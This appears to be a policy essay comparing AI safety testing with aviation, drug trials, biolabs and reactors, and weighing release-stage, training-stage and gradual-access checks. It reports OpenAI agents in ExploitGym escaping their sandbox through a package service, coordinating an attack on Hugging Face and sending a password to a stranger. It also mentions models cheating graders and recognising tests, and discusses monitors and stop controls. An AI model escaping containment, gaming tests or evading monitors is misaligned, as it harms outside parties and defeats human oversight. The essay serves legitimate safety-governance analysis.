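| Aircraft flight tests | An experimental certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration | Ground tests and taxiing, a cautious first flight, then higher speeds and harder manoeuvres | An aircraft can hit only what is beneath or near it |
| Drug trials | An application that the Food and Drug Administration has 30 days to block, approval by an ethics board, and each participant's consent | Animals, then usually 20 to 80 people, then up to several hundred, then up to several thousand | A drug mainly affects the people who take it |
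| High-containment laboratories | Federal registration to hold the most dangerous organisms, and security checks on staff | Staff train before handling live organisms, and precautions increase with the danger | A virus does not look for weaknesses in the building |
| Reactor start-up | A licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which must be satisfied before the operator loads fuel | Fuel loading, a first chain reaction, tests at very low power, then a series of higher levels | Physicists can calculate what should happen at the next level |

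American rules require test flights to take place over open water or sparsely populated land, with little other air traffic. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who compared the company's July incidents to an aircraft that crashes on a test flight and lands on people who weren't passengers. AI testers can follow the same principle as the flight rules by building a simulated network with no bystanders. But once an agent reaches the internet, every computer it finds belongs to somebody, and distance doesn't protect the owners.

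Drug researchers limit how many people they expose before they know what a drug does. In London in 2006, six healthy volunteers received TGN1412, an antibody that had seemed safe in animals. Doctors gave the doses minutes apart, so the first man's reaction came too late to protect the others, and all six became critically ill. Regulators now advise leaving time between the first few volunteers. Developers can likewise run a few agents and read the records before starting more. OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents in its ExploitGym runs when some of them began to organise the attack on Hugging Face.

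A high-containment laboratory is the closest match in one respect, since its staff never intend to release what they study. METR cites nuclear technology and research on dangerous pathogens as precedents for requiring strong security long before deployment. A hazard can also escape a laboratory through a supporting service. In 2007, investigators concluded that foot-and-mouth virus had probably leaked accidentally from a damaged drainage pipe at a research site at Pirbright in southern England and reached nearby farms. OpenAI's agents got out through the service that supplied their software packages, but unlike the virus, they searched for a route and told one another when they found it.

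A reactor's operators raise its power in stages and compare each measurement with a prediction. The Vogtle 3 reactor in the US state of Georgia began commercial operation almost a year after the regulator allowed it to load fuel in August 2022. OpenAI did something similar in August 2026, when it kept its largest planned training run on hold and said it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. An AI developer has no comparable theory for predicting what the larger run will produce, so good behaviour in a small run is weaker evidence than a correct prediction at low power.

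The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 happened during a safety test. Operators wanted to know whether a slowing turbine could briefly run the cooling pumps after a power failure, and they disabled some automatic protections to find out. AI testers also weaken safeguards, to measure what a model can do without them. They can do this more safely if another barrier, such as a sealed network, still works when the model's own safeguards are gone.

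In all four fields, an outside authority can refuse permission before a dangerous test begins. A developer of frontier AI in the United States needs no licence to train or test a model, so the company that wants the result also decides whether the risk is acceptable. Licensing AI tests would be difficult because inspectors would need a standard, and the four fields developed theirs over decades, often after accidents. Some of their precautions, such as starting with a few agents and keeping a barrier that does not depend on the model's good behaviour, need no such standard.

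### Keeping the main check at release

Some of the industry's rules still concentrate on release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet Californian and European legal requirements, applies its assessments of catastrophic risk to released models. It covers internal models only in some cases, for the risk that a model gets around human oversight. OpenAI's separate Preparedness Framework does require safeguards during development for models at its Critical level.

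Testing a model just before release has practical advantages. The model has mostly stopped changing by then, so a test result still describes it a week later. The test also comes before the number of people exposed jumps from a company's staff to millions of customers. Outsiders can see whether a release has happened, which makes a rule about release easier to enforce than one about work inside the company.

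METR accepts much of this reasoning. It points to crash tests for cars and choking-hazard tests for toys, where the main danger is to the buyer, and agrees that testing AI models before release can stop customers from using them for cybercrime or spreading knowledge of weapons. It considers such tests probably necessary but not sufficient. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a check at this stage can stop a model's release.

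The Hugging Face break-in is the best objection. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage, so a rule triggered by release, however strict, would not have applied to it. Internal use is also growing quickly. Transformer reports that the share of OpenAI's computing power devoted to writing internal AI code grew a hundredfold in six months. If a company keeps more of its best AI internal, a release check covers a smaller share of what its models do.

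### Moving checks into training and internal use

Governments were discussing earlier checks before any of these incidents. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), published for an international summit, considered pausing a model's development as well as its deployment.

METR made the fuller argument in January 2025. It recommends that developers forecast what a model will be able to do before they train it, and avoid building one that their protections could not handle. It also says they should secure the weights of current models before making more powerful ones and, at a minimum, test a model for dangerous abilities before wide internal use. METR wants companies to publish how they decide to train larger models, and wants stronger protection for employees who report broken promises. It concedes that openness has a drawback, because thieves are less likely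 to target a model they don't know exists.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes extending companies' existing safety policies to internal use. Before staff could use a model, the developer would test it for scheming and check whether its own controls would work on a model that schemed. The paper also suggests that governments could offer companies access to energy and better security in exchange for information about internal systems. This trade might appeal to a company short of electricity, but it would give officials a reason to keep the arrangement going even when the information was alarming.

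OpenAI moved towards this position after its agents attacked Hugging Face. On 29 September 2026 it proposed safeguards for reinforcement learning, the stage where a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards good results. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the proposal covers how to train, contain and monitor the model.

Several of the measures address faults that the incidents exposed. Graders should penalise a model for cheating. Automated graders should not see its written reasoning, which guards against the mistake Anthropic made with Mythos Preview. Developers should track how often the model recognises tests and set a level at which they would stop. They should store records where nobody can alter them, and attack every service the model can reach, including any stored copy of web pages. A live monitor should pause a run automatically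 when it detects serious misbehaviour.

OpenAI wants to gather such evidence into safety cases for its training runs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces these structured arguments to safety-critical industries. A developer starting a training run cannot yet describe the model the way an engineer can describe a railway signal, so the argument has to depend heavily on the sandbox, the monitors and the people who can stop the run. It also needs revising as the model improves, because later checkpoints may get past barriers that contained earlier ones.

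OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new behaviour emerges at each level of ability. The September proposal did not cover internal use or release. By 18 November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, which slowed releases. Outsiders can't judge whether one of these cases could have led the company to stop a training run until they can read it.

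On 12 October, AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which gives its view of the emerging challenges for organisations that build frontier models. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, describes it as technical guidance on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate models. AISI had good reason to care about those stages because it had just rebuilt its own testing environment after the July incident.

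Earlier checks have a serious drawback: more of the testing would involve models when they are least predictable. OpenAI acknowledges that a model's alignment is less certain during training, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test at the time. OpenAI now has its strongest models attack its own sandboxes. This is probably the best way to find holes, but it pits a capable attacker against a barrier whose weaknesses nobody yet knows. The decision rule applies to these tests too, and OpenAI's September proposal requires a safety analysis before testers use models from a current training run this way.

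METR's emphasis on forecasting has a different weakness, which is that forecasts can be wrong. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would complete its hardest hacking exercise, and two did. A developer that relies on forecasts to decide which models it can safely build needs a wide margin for error, which can make it fall behind competitors. Securing the weights and monitoring internal agents depend less on forecasts, so they are the stronger part of METR's proposal.

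### Treating testing and operation as one process

OpenAI drew a different lesson from its long-running model, whose failures appeared only in limited internal use after the company's tests had missed them. It concluded in July 2026 that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers should give a model a little access, watch it closely, and pause or withdraw that access if something goes wrong. They should then turn the failure into a new test and widen access only after fixing the fault. On this view, the boundary between testing and operation matters less than how quickly the developer can notice a problem and act on it.

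By November, OpenAI had described how protections should change as a model moves from training to practical use. During training, the company relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring. A sealed sandbox would make the model useless for practical work, so once employees or customers start using it, the company depends more on controls in the surrounding software and on the model's alignment, which is the most important safeguard at that stage and the hardest for developers to measure.

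*Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025) sets out a more disciplined version for American defence and intelligence agencies. An agency would begin in a controlled environment, then test the model in realistic work with few permissions, unclassified information and little effect on the outside world. It would gradually relax these limits, but return the model to controlled testing if it behaved worryingly at any point. The agency would also write down the results it expected beforehand, which makes it harder to explain away a bad one.

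METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes repeated assessments of a whole company as much more promising for risks from misalignment than the current practice of assessing one model at release. Repeated reviews can include models that will never go on sale, and reviewers can notice when staff have given an agent new permissions since the last visit. The US agencies' voluntary practices also cover both testing and use, since they advise senior leaders to approve the risk before training, evaluation or deployment, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

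A gradual process can protect people only from harm that somebody notices in time and can reverse. OpenAI's 35-second stop control, which IT之家 reported, helps with an agent that is slowly exploring a network, but not with a password that the agent has already sent to a stranger.

Expanding access gradually can also make it harder to notice when a developer should have stopped. Each increase looks small compared with the last, as with Kwon and Casper's imaginary company, and staff who depend on the model have a growing reason to keep it running. Pistillo and Stix's procedure reduces this danger if the agency keeps to the expectations it set and has the authority to withdraw a model that people find useful. A private developer can adopt the same procedure, but it would be enforcing the rules on itself, often while its customers and investors were waiting for the next release.
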